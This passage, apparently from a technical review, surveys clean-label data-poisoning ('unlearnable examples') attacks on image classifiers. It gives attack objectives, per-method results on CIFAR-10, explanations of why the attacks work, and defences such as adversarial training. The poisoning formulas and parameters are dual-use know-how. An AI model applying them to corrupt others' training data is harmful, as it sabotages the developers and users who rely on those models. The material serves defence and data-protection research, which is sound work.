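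The attack does little damage when the block size, b, is small. With a fully connected surrogate, ResNet-18 reached 89.78% accuracy when b was 1, 80.34% when it was 100, 49.61% when it was 1,000, and 39.68% when it was 4,000. Yuan and Wu conclude that the perturbations have to be computed together so that many slight changes add up. This holds for their method but not for all clean-label attacks, since Fowl and colleagues perturb each image separately and do more damage. The surrogate used by Fowl and colleagues has already trained on the whole dataset, which may give the separate perturbations enough in common.

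Yuan and Wu write in their supplement that the attack is about as strong with one large gradient step as with ten small ones. Their CIFAR-10 results for a small convolutional network support this at t = 8, with accuracies of 39.97% for one step and 40.52% for ten. Their MNIST results do not support it at larger values of t. At t = 512, the same kind of network reached 81.13% accuracy with one step and 19.25% with ten.

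This attack is still slow. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite a comparison by Sadasivan and colleagues in which it took 5.2 hours, while error-maximising noise took about half an hour.

### Patterns that need little or no optimisation

Even a fixed random pattern for each class can make a network generalise poorly if it trains for long enough. Later methods use patterns that are nearly as simple but work more reliably.

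Yu and colleagues generate synthetic noise without using the images. They draw small sets of random numbers from a separate Gaussian distribution for each class and enlarge them to image size, which gives coarse patches of colour. Liu and colleagues generated this noise for CIFAR-10 in 2.5 seconds, and a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data reached a test accuracy of 23.92%.

The pattern can work even if it covers only part of an image. Huang and colleagues confined their per-class error-minimising noise to a square of 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, and pasted it at a random position in each one. ResNet-18 reached 19.19% test accuracy with this square and 87.23% with a square of 8 × 8 pixels, so the method stops working when the square is too small.

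Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced autoregressive noise in 2022. The poisoner starts from a few random numbers and computes each further value as a weighted sum of neighbouring values already filled in. Each class has its own weights, so the noise on two pictures of frogs follows the same rule but differs because the starting numbers are random. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.57%. Generating it requires no surrogate model, but it took more than four hours.

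In 2022, Wu and colleagues changed only one pixel in each image, in the same way for every image of a class. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong compared eight methods on a pretrained ResNet-50, the one-pixel method reduced accuracy to 32.21%, and only error-minimising noise reduced it further.

Not all of these methods limit the change in each colour value to 8/255. The one-pixel method can change its pixel by any amount. The synthetic and autoregressive methods limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 1, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 would give 1.74, so the limit of 1 allows less change in total, but it lets some values change by much more than 8/255.

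The limit on the size of the changes can decide whether a method works. Liu and colleagues tested Sadasivan and colleagues' class-by-class blurring method, which in its original form moves colour values by about 22/255 on average. ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images reached 24.74% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues clipped the changes to 8/255, it reached 87.45%, only 4 points below its accuracy with unaltered data.

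### Perturbations from a linear classifier

The surrogate in Liu and colleagues' own method, published in January 2026, is a linear classifier, which computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of the colour values. For CIFAR-10 it has 30,720 weights. The poisoner trains it on the unaltered images, fixes its weights, and computes a pattern D for each image X in 30 gradient steps:

choose D to minimise λ × L(h(D), Y) + (1 − λ) × KL(h(X − D), uniform)

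Here h is the linear classifier and λ is 0.9. The first term is small if the classifier can predict the correct label from the pattern alone. The second is small if the classifier gives every class about the same probability for X − D. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's output is from equal probabilities. The poisoner then publishes X − D, so the perturbation P is −D.

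Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is absent or misleading in unaltered data. Their method also resembles Fowl and colleagues' in that the first term produces a form of error-maximising noise against its own surrogate. Because the classifier is linear, its scores for X − D are its scores for X minus its scores for D. If D alone gets a high score for "cat", subtracting D lowers that score for the image.

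The noise transfers surprisingly well to networks that can compute far more than weighted sums. After training on the altered CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-50 reached 20.32% test accuracy, MobileNet-V2 14.05% and VGG-19 15.22%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 reached 2.11%. Computing the noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and about 11 hours for class-targeted error-maximising noise.

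### Results on fully altered CIFAR-10

The table lists results from experiments in which the poisoner altered every training image. No colour value changed by more than 8/255 unless the table gives another limit. "Length 1" means that the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's colour values was at most 1.

| Method | Limit | Network | Unaltered data | Altered data | Measured by |
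|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Confuse (2019) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 91.92% | 41.10% | Yuan and Wu |
| Deep Confuse (2019) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 31.10% | Fowl and colleagues |
| Error-minimising, per image (2021) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 94.77% | 19.93% | Huang and colleagues |
| Error-minimising, per class (2021) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 16.42% | Huang and colleagues |
| Error-maximising, untargeted (2021) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 6.25% | Fowl and colleagues |
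| Error-maximising, class-targeted (2021) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 7.25% | Fowl and colleagues |
| Neural tangent, t = 8 (2021) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 91.92% | 33.29% | Yuan and Wu |
| Synthetic, per class | Length 1 | ResNet-18 | 91.45% | 23.92% | Liu and colleagues |
| Autoregressive (2022) | Length 1 | ResNet-18 | 91.45% | 17.57% | Liu and colleagues |
| One pixel (2022) | One pixel, any change | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Not given | 32.21% | Hapuarachchi and Xiong |
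| Self-Ensemble Protection (2022) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 91.45% | 8.94% | Liu and colleagues |
| Linear classifier (2026) | 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 92.11% | 12.77% | Liu and colleagues |

The two rows for Deep Confuse differ by 10 points with the same network and limit, so gaps of that size between rows measured by different people mean little. The neural tangent attack was stronger than Deep Confuse when it appeared, but several simpler methods have since outperformed it.

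### Why tests of error-maximising noise disagree

Fowl and colleagues' error-maximising noise produced the lowest figure in the table, 6.25%, but two other groups found this kind of noise weak. In Huang and colleagues' test, the per-image version did not stop ResNet-18 from learning, so they turned to minimising the error instead. Their per-class error-maximising noise worked only in part, because accuracy peaked at about 50% before collapsing and a trainer could have stopped at the peak. In 2026, Hapuarachchi and Xiong measured 76.56% accuracy with error-maximising noise, the highest among their eight methods.

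The number of gradient steps probably explains most of Huang and colleagues' result. They used 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also tested smaller numbers. ResNet-18 reached 76.35% accuracy with noise from a one-step method, 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. A few steps are often enough to make a fixed network mislabel an image, but further steps keep raising the loss, and the extra change evidently matters for training. Liu and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to the number of steps. Fowl and colleagues did not test 20 steps, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

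The untargeted results may also partly reflect luck. Fowl and colleagues write that untargeted noise depends heavily on its random starting point, which affects the class each image moves towards. Some of their altered datasets did much less damage than others, and their reported untargeted figures come from one of the more damaging ones. An owner can also choose a more damaging version by training a test network on several before publishing. For anyone who computes the noise only once, the 7.25% from the more stable class-targeted version is a better guide.

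The 2026 result needs a different explanation. Hapuarachchi and Xiong used altered images from Yu and colleagues, who had found error-maximising noise to be stronger than the neural tangent attack. Hapuarachchi and Xiong found the reverse, which suggests that the way they trained the network made the difference. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for 30 passes with a low learning rate of 0.001, without the usual random flipping and cropping of images (data augmentation). Fowl and colleagues had trained from random weights for 100 passes.

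Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from random weights both with and without augmentation, which helps to separate the causes. The table shows their results beside those for the pretrained network. For error-maximising noise, they used the class-targeted version.

| Noise | Random weights, augmentation | Random weights, no augmentation | Pretrained weights, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 24.82% | 21.43% | 30.76% |
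| Error-maximising | 19.11% | 35.90% | 76.56% |
| Neural tangent | 30.22% | 27.60% | 55.32% |
| Synthetic | 23.92% | 16.06% | 47.30% |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 16.89% | 57.95% |

Training without augmentation raised accuracy by 17 points for error-maximising noise and lowered it slightly for the other four. Part of the 76.56% is therefore due to a training choice that weakens this method in particular. Switching to the pretrained network raised accuracy for all five, by 9 points for error-minimising noise and by about 41 for both error-maximising and autoregressive noise. A pretrained network can already recognise many objects, and a low learning rate keeps its weights close to their starting values, so it relies less on the pattern in the noise.

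The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the last column also has a deeper network, a different learning rate and fewer passes through the data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also give no accuracy for the same network trained on unaltered images, so the size of the drop is unknown. Isolating the effect of the starting weights would require training one architecture on one set of altered images, from both random and pretrained weights, with everything else the same.

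The three results are compatible once their conditions are taken into account. Error-maximising noise can push a network's accuracy below chance when the poisoner computes it over hundreds of steps and the trainer starts from random weights. An image owner cannot count on random starting weights, because many developers start from public pretrained networks. In the one test that used such a network, error-minimising noise protected the images far better than error-maximising noise.

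## Why correctly labelled images can teach the wrong rule

Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs they had altered. It classified 99.99% of the altered photographs correctly, but only 6.16% of the unaltered originals. The labels were correct in both cases, so the network had learned a rule that works on altered images but fails on ordinary ones.

Researchers have two main explanations. The wrong-class explanation is that the perturbation contains features of another class, so the label looks correct to a person but doesn't match the features the network uses. The shortcut explanation is that the perturbation is a pattern that predicts the label but is unrelated to what the picture shows.

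### Right for a person, wrong for a network

Class-targeted error-maximising noise makes the surrogate classify an airplane image as a cat, while the label stays "airplane". If the noise contains features that networks generally use to recognise cats, a network trained on these images should learn to classify cats as airplanes.

The network's mistakes fit this prediction. Fowl and colleagues found that, on unaltered test images, it confused the classes that the poisoner had paired when computing the noise. The noise moved every class three places down the list, so the network tended to label cats as airplanes, frogs as cats and trucks as frogs.

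They then kept the altered images but replaced each label with the one the surrogate gave the image, so an altered airplane was labelled "cat". A person would call nearly all of these labels wrong, yet ResNet-18's test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the labels were the surrogate's full class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were only its top class. A trainer could not use this as a repair, because it requires the surrogate, which the poisoner trained on the unaltered images.

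One objection is that the new network might be copying the surrogate's decisions from its labels, even if the altered images contain no useful features. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 surrogate label photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, and trained a network on those photographs and labels. The network reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so copying can explain some of the improvement but probably not most of it. The control is imperfect, because house numbers may carry less information about how the surrogate classifies animals and vehicles than altered pictures of animals and vehicles do.

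Another of their experiments is harder to explain by copying alone. They removed every photograph of a cat from the relabelled class-targeted images. The only images labelled "cat" were then altered airplanes, but the trained network still recognised unaltered cats. It failed on frogs, because the removed cat photographs had been the only images labelled "frog". It tended to call frogs "truck", the new label of the altered frog photographs, so it had also learned from the frogs' visible features and not only from the noise.

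The relabelling test comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. As Fowl and colleagues describe it, the paper showed that images contain non-robust features, which are useful for classification but which small perturbations can disrupt. Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets that looked mislabelled and found that networks trained on them did surprisingly well on ordinary images. Their account explains why noise from a surrogate trained to resist altered inputs did little harm. Such a surrogate relies less on non-robust features, so raising its loss does not produce the kind of noise that misleads an ordinary network.

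### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and each example is a list of 10,001 independent, normally distributed numbers. One number is legible to a person. Its mean is 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The other 10,000 are too faint for a person to use. Each has a mean of 0.05 in class +1 and −0.05 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A person who judges by the legible number alone is right 95% of the time.

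The learner gives each number a weight equal to its mean in class +1 divided by its variance. It multiplies every number by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts class +1 if the total is positive. The legible number gets a weight of 1/0.36 = 2.78, and each faint one gets 0.05. For an unaltered example of class +1, the total has

mean = 2.78 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 27.78

standard deviation = √(2.78² × 0.36 + 10,000 × 0.05²) = 5.27

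The mean is 5.27 standard deviations above zero, so accuracy is near 100%. The faint numbers contribute 25 of the 27.78, nine times as much as the legible number.

Now a poisoner shifts every faint number in the training set by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, towards the other class. The legible numbers do not change, so a person still finds the labels as accurate as before. But the shift reverses the sign of each faint number's mean, so the learner gives each faint number a weight of −0.05. It classifies the altered examples as well as it did the originals. For an unaltered example of class +1, however, the mean total is 2.78 − 25 = −22.22, so z = −4.2 and accuracy is about 0.001%.

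Flipping every label would have much the same effect, reversing the sign of every weight and giving z = −5.3. The clean-label attack is slightly weaker because the legible number still has the right weight, but the faint numbers together outweigh it.

The example also reproduces the relabelling test. If the trainer swaps the labels of the shifted examples, the model learns the right weights for the faint numbers and the wrong weight for the legible one. This gives z = 4.2 and an accuracy of about 99.999% on unaltered examples.

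If the poisoner shifts only 40% of the examples, the faint means shrink from 0.05 to 0.01 but keep their signs. The total for an unaltered example has a mean of 7.78 and a standard deviation of 1.94, so z = 4.0 and accuracy stays near 100%.

Real networks tolerate a much larger poisoned share than this learner. With 80% of the examples shifted, the learner's accuracy would be about 0.02%, but when Fowl and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 88.23%. The learner fails because it treats the 10,000 faint numbers as independent. In a mixture of shifted and unshifted examples, the faint numbers of each class rise and fall together, which makes the variance of their sum 17 times larger. A learner that allowed for this would rely more on the legible number and get about 87% right. It would still fail if every example were shifted, because the training data would then contain no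 evidence that the faint numbers are unreliable.

Liu and colleagues offer another reason why unaltered images protect a network. They assume that the average loss gradient for altered images is at right angles to the one for unaltered images, and they report experimental support for this. To a first approximation, one training step then lowers the loss on unaltered images by

η(1 − α)‖∇L‖²

where η is the step size, α is the poisoned share and ∇L is the gradient of that loss. The altered images slow down learning from the unaltered ones but do not reverse it. This fits a shortcut better than it fits wrong-class features, which would pull the weights in the opposite direction.

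### The perturbation as a shortcut

Shortcuts also occur in ordinary data. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of networks that fail to recognise cows without a grassy background, and argues that the perturbations in clean-label generalisation attacks work in the same way. Once a network can predict the labels from the perturbations, its training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it what the pictures show.

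To test this, they separated the noise from the images, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the noise alone. It fitted 100% of the perturbations from Deep Confuse, the neural tangent attack, error-minimising noise and class-targeted error-maximising noise, which means that these perturbations are linearly separable by class. It fitted 91.5% of those from untargeted error-maximising noise. The same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

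This shows that a simple pattern is available, but not that networks use it. Yu and colleagues therefore tested synthetic noise that they had designed to be linearly separable, and it lowered ResNet-18's test accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%. Liu and colleagues found this noise less damaging, partly because they limited it to a length of 1 instead of about 1.3.

A useful shortcut must survive any changes the trainer makes to the images. Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for an attack to succeed, but another of their experiments contradicts this. When they generated separate values for each pixel instead of patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the attack failed against networks trained with random cropping and flipping. Cropping moves a pattern by a few pixels, which changes a large patch much less than it changes fine-grained noise.

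Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether networks rely on the noise. They added perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen test images and counted how often the trained network predicted the class associated with the noise. The network largely ignored the picture, predicting the noise's class 99.52% of the time for autoregressive noise, 96.36% for their own linear-classifier noise and 88.49% for neural tangent noise.

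The result was only 17.97% for robust error-minimising noise, a variant whose surrogate is trained to resist altered inputs. But a linear classifier can fit nearly all of this noise. Perturbations can therefore be linearly separable even if the network doesn't learn to classify them separately from their images.

A shortcut should also affect accuracy differently than wrong-class features do. Suppose the worked example has one more number, which is unrelated to the class in unaltered data and varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. The poisoner leaves the faint numbers alone and moves this one by 0.1, upwards in class +1 and downwards in class −1. The learner gives it a weight of 100,000. In unaltered examples, it then adds only random variation with a standard deviation of 100, which is much larger than the useful total of 27.78. Accuracy falls to about 61%, close to guessing.

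Shifting the faint numbers reversed the learner's answers, whereas the shortcut only obscures the useful evidence. Accuracy well below chance is therefore a sign that the model has learned features of the wrong class. Fowl and colleagues, for example, measured 6.25% accuracy on ten classes, where chance is 10%.

### Autoregressive noise as a counterexample

The noise does not have to be linearly separable for an attack to work. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, repeated the test on newer kinds of noise. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of unaltered images, yet autoregressive noise still ruins ordinary convolutional networks.

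Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, had designed this noise to be easy for a convolutional network to recognise. A simplified version in one dimension shows how. Suppose that in one class, each value is 0.4 times the previous value plus 0.6 times the one before that. If the random starting values are 2 and −1, the next two are 0.8 and −0.28. Now take any three neighbouring values a, b and c and compute

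0.6a + 0.4b − c

The answer is always zero, whatever the starting values were. Noise from another class follows a different rule and generally gives other answers. A convolutional network applies the same small calculation across an image, so it can easily learn to check for such a rule. The 2022 paper proves that a suitable calculation exists for every autoregressive pattern and describes a three-layer convolutional network, with weights set by hand, that sorts the patterns perfectly.

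A linear classifier cannot do this. Starting values of −2 and 1 are as likely as 2 and −1, and they produce the same pattern with every sign flipped. Flipping the signs of a pattern also flips the sign of the score that a linear classifier gives to each class, apart from any constant terms, so the highest-scoring class becomes the lowest-scoring one. The classifier can get at most one pattern of each pair right, which limits its accuracy on new patterns to about half.

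Autoregressive noise is therefore still a shortcut, but only for networks that can detect relations between neighbouring pixels.

### Comparing the two explanations

The network trains on whole images, never the noise alone, so it also matters whether the altered images are linearly separable. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that some altered datasets are. In one experiment, a linear classifier correctly sorted 49,963 of 50,000 altered CIFAR-10 images.

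The table compares four kinds of noise. Most of the figures come from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). They include the test accuracy of a three-layer fully connected network. Each unit in this network takes input from the whole previous layer, and the network has no built-in search for local patterns.

The last column comes from the 2023 paper by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18 on altered images, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on 5,000 unaltered images, keeping the other layers fixed. The column gives the best test accuracy from any stage of training. A high score means the network had learned useful features despite its poor predictions. A network with random weights scored 35.97%.

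| Noise | Linear fit to noise alone | Linear fit to whole images | ResNet-18 | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 with new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.99% | 94.45% | 62.12% | – |
| Error-minimising | 99.32% | 99.37% | 24.17% | 28.54% | 39.56% |
| Neural tangent | 99.94% | 95.02% | 23.11% | 44.81% | 57.12% |
| Error-maximising | 86.53% | 56.96% | 11.21% | 61.03% | 69.99% |
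| Autoregressive | 42.09% | 48.13% | 17.41% | 62.02% | 58.73% |

Error-minimising noise fits the shortcut explanation best. A linear classifier can separate the altered images by class almost perfectly, both networks perform worse, and ResNet-18 learns few features that help it classify unaltered images. The synthetic noise and the linear-classifier noise are shortcuts because of how they are made.

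Error-maximising noise, by contrast, barely affects the fully connected network, although a linear classifier can sort most of the noise. ResNet-18 learns more useful features from these images than from any of the others in the table, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that those features kept improving throughout training. The wrong-class explanation predicts this pattern if the noise consists of features that convolutional networks use and the fully connected network does not. However, the 56.96% figure for whole images is uncertain because Hapuarachchi and Xiong measured 76.12%.

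Autoregressive noise leaves the fully connected network unharmed for a different reason, as this network can't easily detect relations between neighbouring pixels. The last column does not contradict the shortcut explanation for this noise, because ResNet-18 learned its useful features early and then lost them as it came to rely on the noise.

Neural tangent noise may produce both shortcuts and wrong-class features, because any change that raises the loss on unaltered images scores well under Yuan and Wu's formula. The altered images are almost linearly separable, and the trained network usually classifies by the noise when researchers move it to another picture. But ResNet-18's features improve throughout training, as they do with error-maximising noise.

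### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose a single measure for all these methods: mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one quantity by knowing another. They measure it between the features a trained network computes for an unaltered image and those it computes for the altered version. If the mutual information is low, what the network learned about altered images should be of little use on unaltered ones.

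Mutual information is difficult to estimate for long lists of features, so the researchers averaged many one-dimensional estimates. The result was 0.7122 for a network trained on unaltered data and 0.6747 with random noise. It was lower for every effective attack, including error-minimising noise (0.6400), error-maximising noise (0.5871) and autoregressive noise (0.5622).

Across the methods they tested, the loss of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. The correlations for linear separability were 0.03 for the noise and 0.28 for whole images. The gap is smaller on the same nine attacks, without the harmless random noise that only the 0.78 includes. The correlation for mutual information, calculated from their results, is then 0.70. It falls to 0.57 without the researchers' own attack, which they designed to reduce mutual information.

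They also tried lowering mutual information deliberately. When they added this goal to error-minimising noise, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%, and their own attack reduced it to 9.95%. These results suggest that the measure is useful for designing attacks, but they do not rule out shortcuts as an explanation. Their attack gives images of the same class similar features, and a linear classifier can fit 99.91% of the images it produces.

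Other results in the paper suggest that mutual information isn't a complete explanation. With ordinary training, error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by 0.0722 and accuracy by 70.28 percentage points. When the researchers trained the network to resist small input changes, the same noise lowered mutual information by 0.0731 but accuracy by only 0.53 points. The measure also doesn't distinguish a network that has learned wrong-class features from one that has learned a shortcut, since both would compute different features for the altered and unaltered versions of an image.

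### Linearisation

Liu and colleagues suggest that altered images make a deep network behave more like a linear classifier, which limits what it can learn. They test this indirectly by altering test images with a single large gradient step, an attack that works well when the loss changes almost linearly with the pixel values. They take a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the network is more linear.

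They compared networks trained on data that were half altered with networks trained only on unaltered data. When test images were changed by 1/255, accuracy fell by 9.60 to 25.44 percentage points more in the networks trained on half-altered data, depending on which of eight kinds of noise was used. Error-maximising noise had the largest effect, but autoregressive noise had nearly as large an effect, at 25.15 points, so the effect is not limited to linearly separable noise.

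But the networks in this experiment still worked well on ordinary images. With half of the training data altered by Liu and colleagues' own method, ResNet-18 reached 89.73% accuracy on unattacked test images, compared with 87.69% for the network trained on unaltered data. The property that the attack measured therefore did not stop the network from generalising. That property may not have been linearity, because a network that relies on faint patterns is easy to fool with faint changes, whether or not it combines those patterns linearly. Both wrong-class features and shortcuts would produce this result.

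### Can one explanation cover every method?

None of the narrower explanations covers every method. The linear separability explanation fails for autoregressive noise, and the relabelling test supports the wrong-class feature explanation only for error-maximising noise. Explanations based on mutual information and vulnerability to small changes apply more widely, but they describe the trained network without identifying what it learned from the noise.

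A broader version of the shortcut explanation fits the evidence. In every successful attack, the altered images contain a pattern that predicts the label and is easier for the network to learn than the visible content. The network's accuracy on unaltered images falls towards chance if they lack that pattern, and can fall below chance if they contain it but it belongs to another class. How easy the pattern is to learn depends on the network, which is why error-maximising and autoregressive noise can greatly reduce ResNet-18's accuracy but barely affect a fully connected network's.

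## What restores accuracy when the labels are right but the inputs are altered

The simplest remedy for a clean-label attack is to add training images that lack the poisoner's pattern. Other remedies remove the pattern from the images or make the network less likely to rely on it.

### Unaltered images in the training set

Huang et al. and Fowl et al. trained ResNet-18 on mixtures of altered and unaltered CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they also trained it on only the unaltered images in each mixture. The table gives test accuracy.

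| Share altered | Error-minimising noise: unaltered part alone | Error-minimising noise: whole mixture | Error-maximising noise: unaltered part alone | Error-maximising noise: whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 93.90% | 93.65% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | – | – |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
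| 90% | – | – | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 100% | – | 19.93% | – | 6.25% |

Error-minimising noise lowers accuracy by only 8 points when 80% of the training images are altered, but by 75 points when all of them are. When Huang and colleagues trained a network on the altered 80% alone, it learned little of use. The noise therefore remains effective on the images that carry it, but the 10,000 unaltered images are enough for the network to learn what the classes look like.

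These attacks are weak when measured against the full baseline (accuracy with nothing altered). Error-maximising noise on half of CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. The attacks do almost no harm relative to the reduced baseline (accuracy without the altered images), where the largest loss in the table is 0.3 points. The largest that Fowl and colleagues measured on ImageNet was 1.6 points, with half of the images altered.

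A data owner can be fairly satisfied with the same results, since the altered images add only a little accuracy. When 80% of the images carried error-minimising noise, those images raised accuracy by 2.55 points. Without the noise they would have raised it by 10.65 points, so they kept about a quarter of their value. With error-maximising noise, the altered images kept 5% of their value when they made up 80% of the data and 25% when they made up 90%.

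Unaltered pictures of other people can also weaken an individual's protection. In the face-recognition experiment with 50 protected people, Fowl and colleagues' noise cut the recognition rate for those people to 8%, half the rate with Huang and colleagues' noise. But Huang and colleagues found that a network trained on the same kind of mixture of altered and unaltered pictures could still judge fairly well whether two new photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525 people.

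### Attacks designed for small poisoned shares

The noise in these mixtures was meant for whole datasets. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) instead presents an attack for a poisoner who can add examples but cannot change existing ones. As in the two-level problem, the poisoner wants to raise the loss on unaltered validation images. The attack uses second derivatives to estimate how the poison changes the trained weights. A separate network, trained to generate the poisoned examples, can make tens of thousands at once. The poisoner knows the training data, the trainer's network and the training procedure, but not the test set.

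In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) report that adding 3% poisoned data lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points and a small convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11. These drops are modest, but per poisoned image the attack was far more effective than error-minimising noise, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when it covered 20% of CIFAR-10.

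The 2023 paper examines whether a better attack could do much more damage. Poisoning had changed the MNIST network's weights by 74% of their original size. When the researchers changed the weights directly, by only 50%, accuracy fell by 24.78 percentage points. Much more harmful weights therefore exist near the original ones, but there may be no poisoned data that leads training to them.

Training can settle at a given set of weights only if the average gradient there is zero:

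(1 − λ) × (gradient on clean data) + λ × (gradient on poisoned data) = 0

Here λ is the poisoned share of the combined data. If λ is 3%, the poisoned examples can cancel the clean gradient only if their average gradient is about 32 times as large and points the opposite way. If the poisoner alters the whole training set, λ is 1 and there is no clean gradient to cancel. This helps to explain why damage rises so sharply as the poisoned share nears 100%.

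For some models, the gradients of poisoned examples cannot grow large enough. Take logistic regression with two classes, and let t be the score that the target weights give an example's own label, positive if they classify it correctly. Multiplying the example's gradient by the weights and adding up the results gives

−t / (1 + eᵗ)

This quantity has no upper limit, but it never falls below about −0.278. If its average over the clean data is a positive number c, the poisoner must add at least c/0.278 poisoned examples for every clean one to produce those weights, whatever inputs and labels they choose. When c is 0.14, for instance, the poisoner needs about one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a single extreme point can have an arbitrarily large gradient.

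The threshold applies to one set of target weights, so it does not by itself limit how far accuracy can fall. A poisoner with too few examples to reach one harmful set of weights might still reach another. In a deep network, a zero gradient at the target weights also does not guarantee that training will reach them.

Lu and colleagues call their attacks clean-label because the added examples are not visibly mislabelled. This standard is looser than limiting changes to a correctly labelled picture to 8/255. Bouaziz and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to the level of random guessing with 1% poison, but their poisoner could choose the labels and saw the weights at every step.

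### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to make networks resist altered inputs. Before each update of the weights, the trainer moves every image in the batch, within some radius ρ, in the direction that raises the loss:

choose θ to minimise the largest L(f(X + A; θ), Y) that any change A within ρ can cause

In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 images that a poisoner had altered by up to 8/255. They devised the robust error-minimising noise in the last column.

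| Training radius ρ | Unaltered data | Error-minimising | Error-maximising | Neural tangent | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% | 48.16% |

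Fowl and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the recovery. If the poisoner moved each colour value by at most 8/255, the original image lies within 8/255 of the altered one. A network that correctly classifies every image within that distance must also classify the original correctly. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy recovers at much smaller radii, such as 1/255 for error-maximising noise.

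Fu and colleagues examined the training loss instead. Error-minimising noise brings the loss close to zero, but the trainer's changes to the images raise it again. As the radius of those changes grows, the loss curve on altered images comes to match the curve on unaltered ones. A network trained this way also gains little from a pattern so faint that a change of 1/255 or 2/255 can hide it.

Adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 5 points. Fowl and colleagues cite a larger loss on ImageNet, where it reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. With 7 gradient steps per image, as Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it also takes about eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

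Adversarial training with a smaller radius sacrifices less accuracy, provided the radius is large enough to counter the poisoning. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Fu and colleagues measured 80.66% accuracy with ordinary training on unaltered images. Error-minimising noise reduced this to 1.26%, but adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 raised it back to 74.88%.

#### Noise that survives adversarial training

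Fu and colleagues' robust noise keeps the loss low even after the trainer has tried to raise it:

choose θ and P to minimise the largest L(f(X + P + A; θ), Y) that any change A within ρ can cause

The poisoner's limit must be larger than the trainer's radius. Otherwise the trainer could cancel the perturbation by choosing A = −P, and the loss would be at least as high as on the original image. The perturbation must also remain effective after random cropping and flipping, so the poisoner averages over many such transformations when computing it. When Fu and colleagues left out this averaging, a network trained at a radius of 2/255 reached 91.69% accuracy, compared with 25.41% when they included it.

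In 2026, Hapuarachchi and Xiong compared eight kinds of noise under adversarial training, using VGG-19 and a radius of 4/255. Without any noise, this network typically reaches about 85% accuracy. It reached 83.41% with neural tangent noise, between 79% and 86% with four other kinds, and 72.41% with error-minimising noise. Accuracy was lower with robust error-minimising noise, at 51.09%, and lowest with the method that changes one pixel per image, at 12.20%. The one-pixel result makes sense because adversarial training that moves each colour value by up to 4/255 cannot undo a change from black to white.

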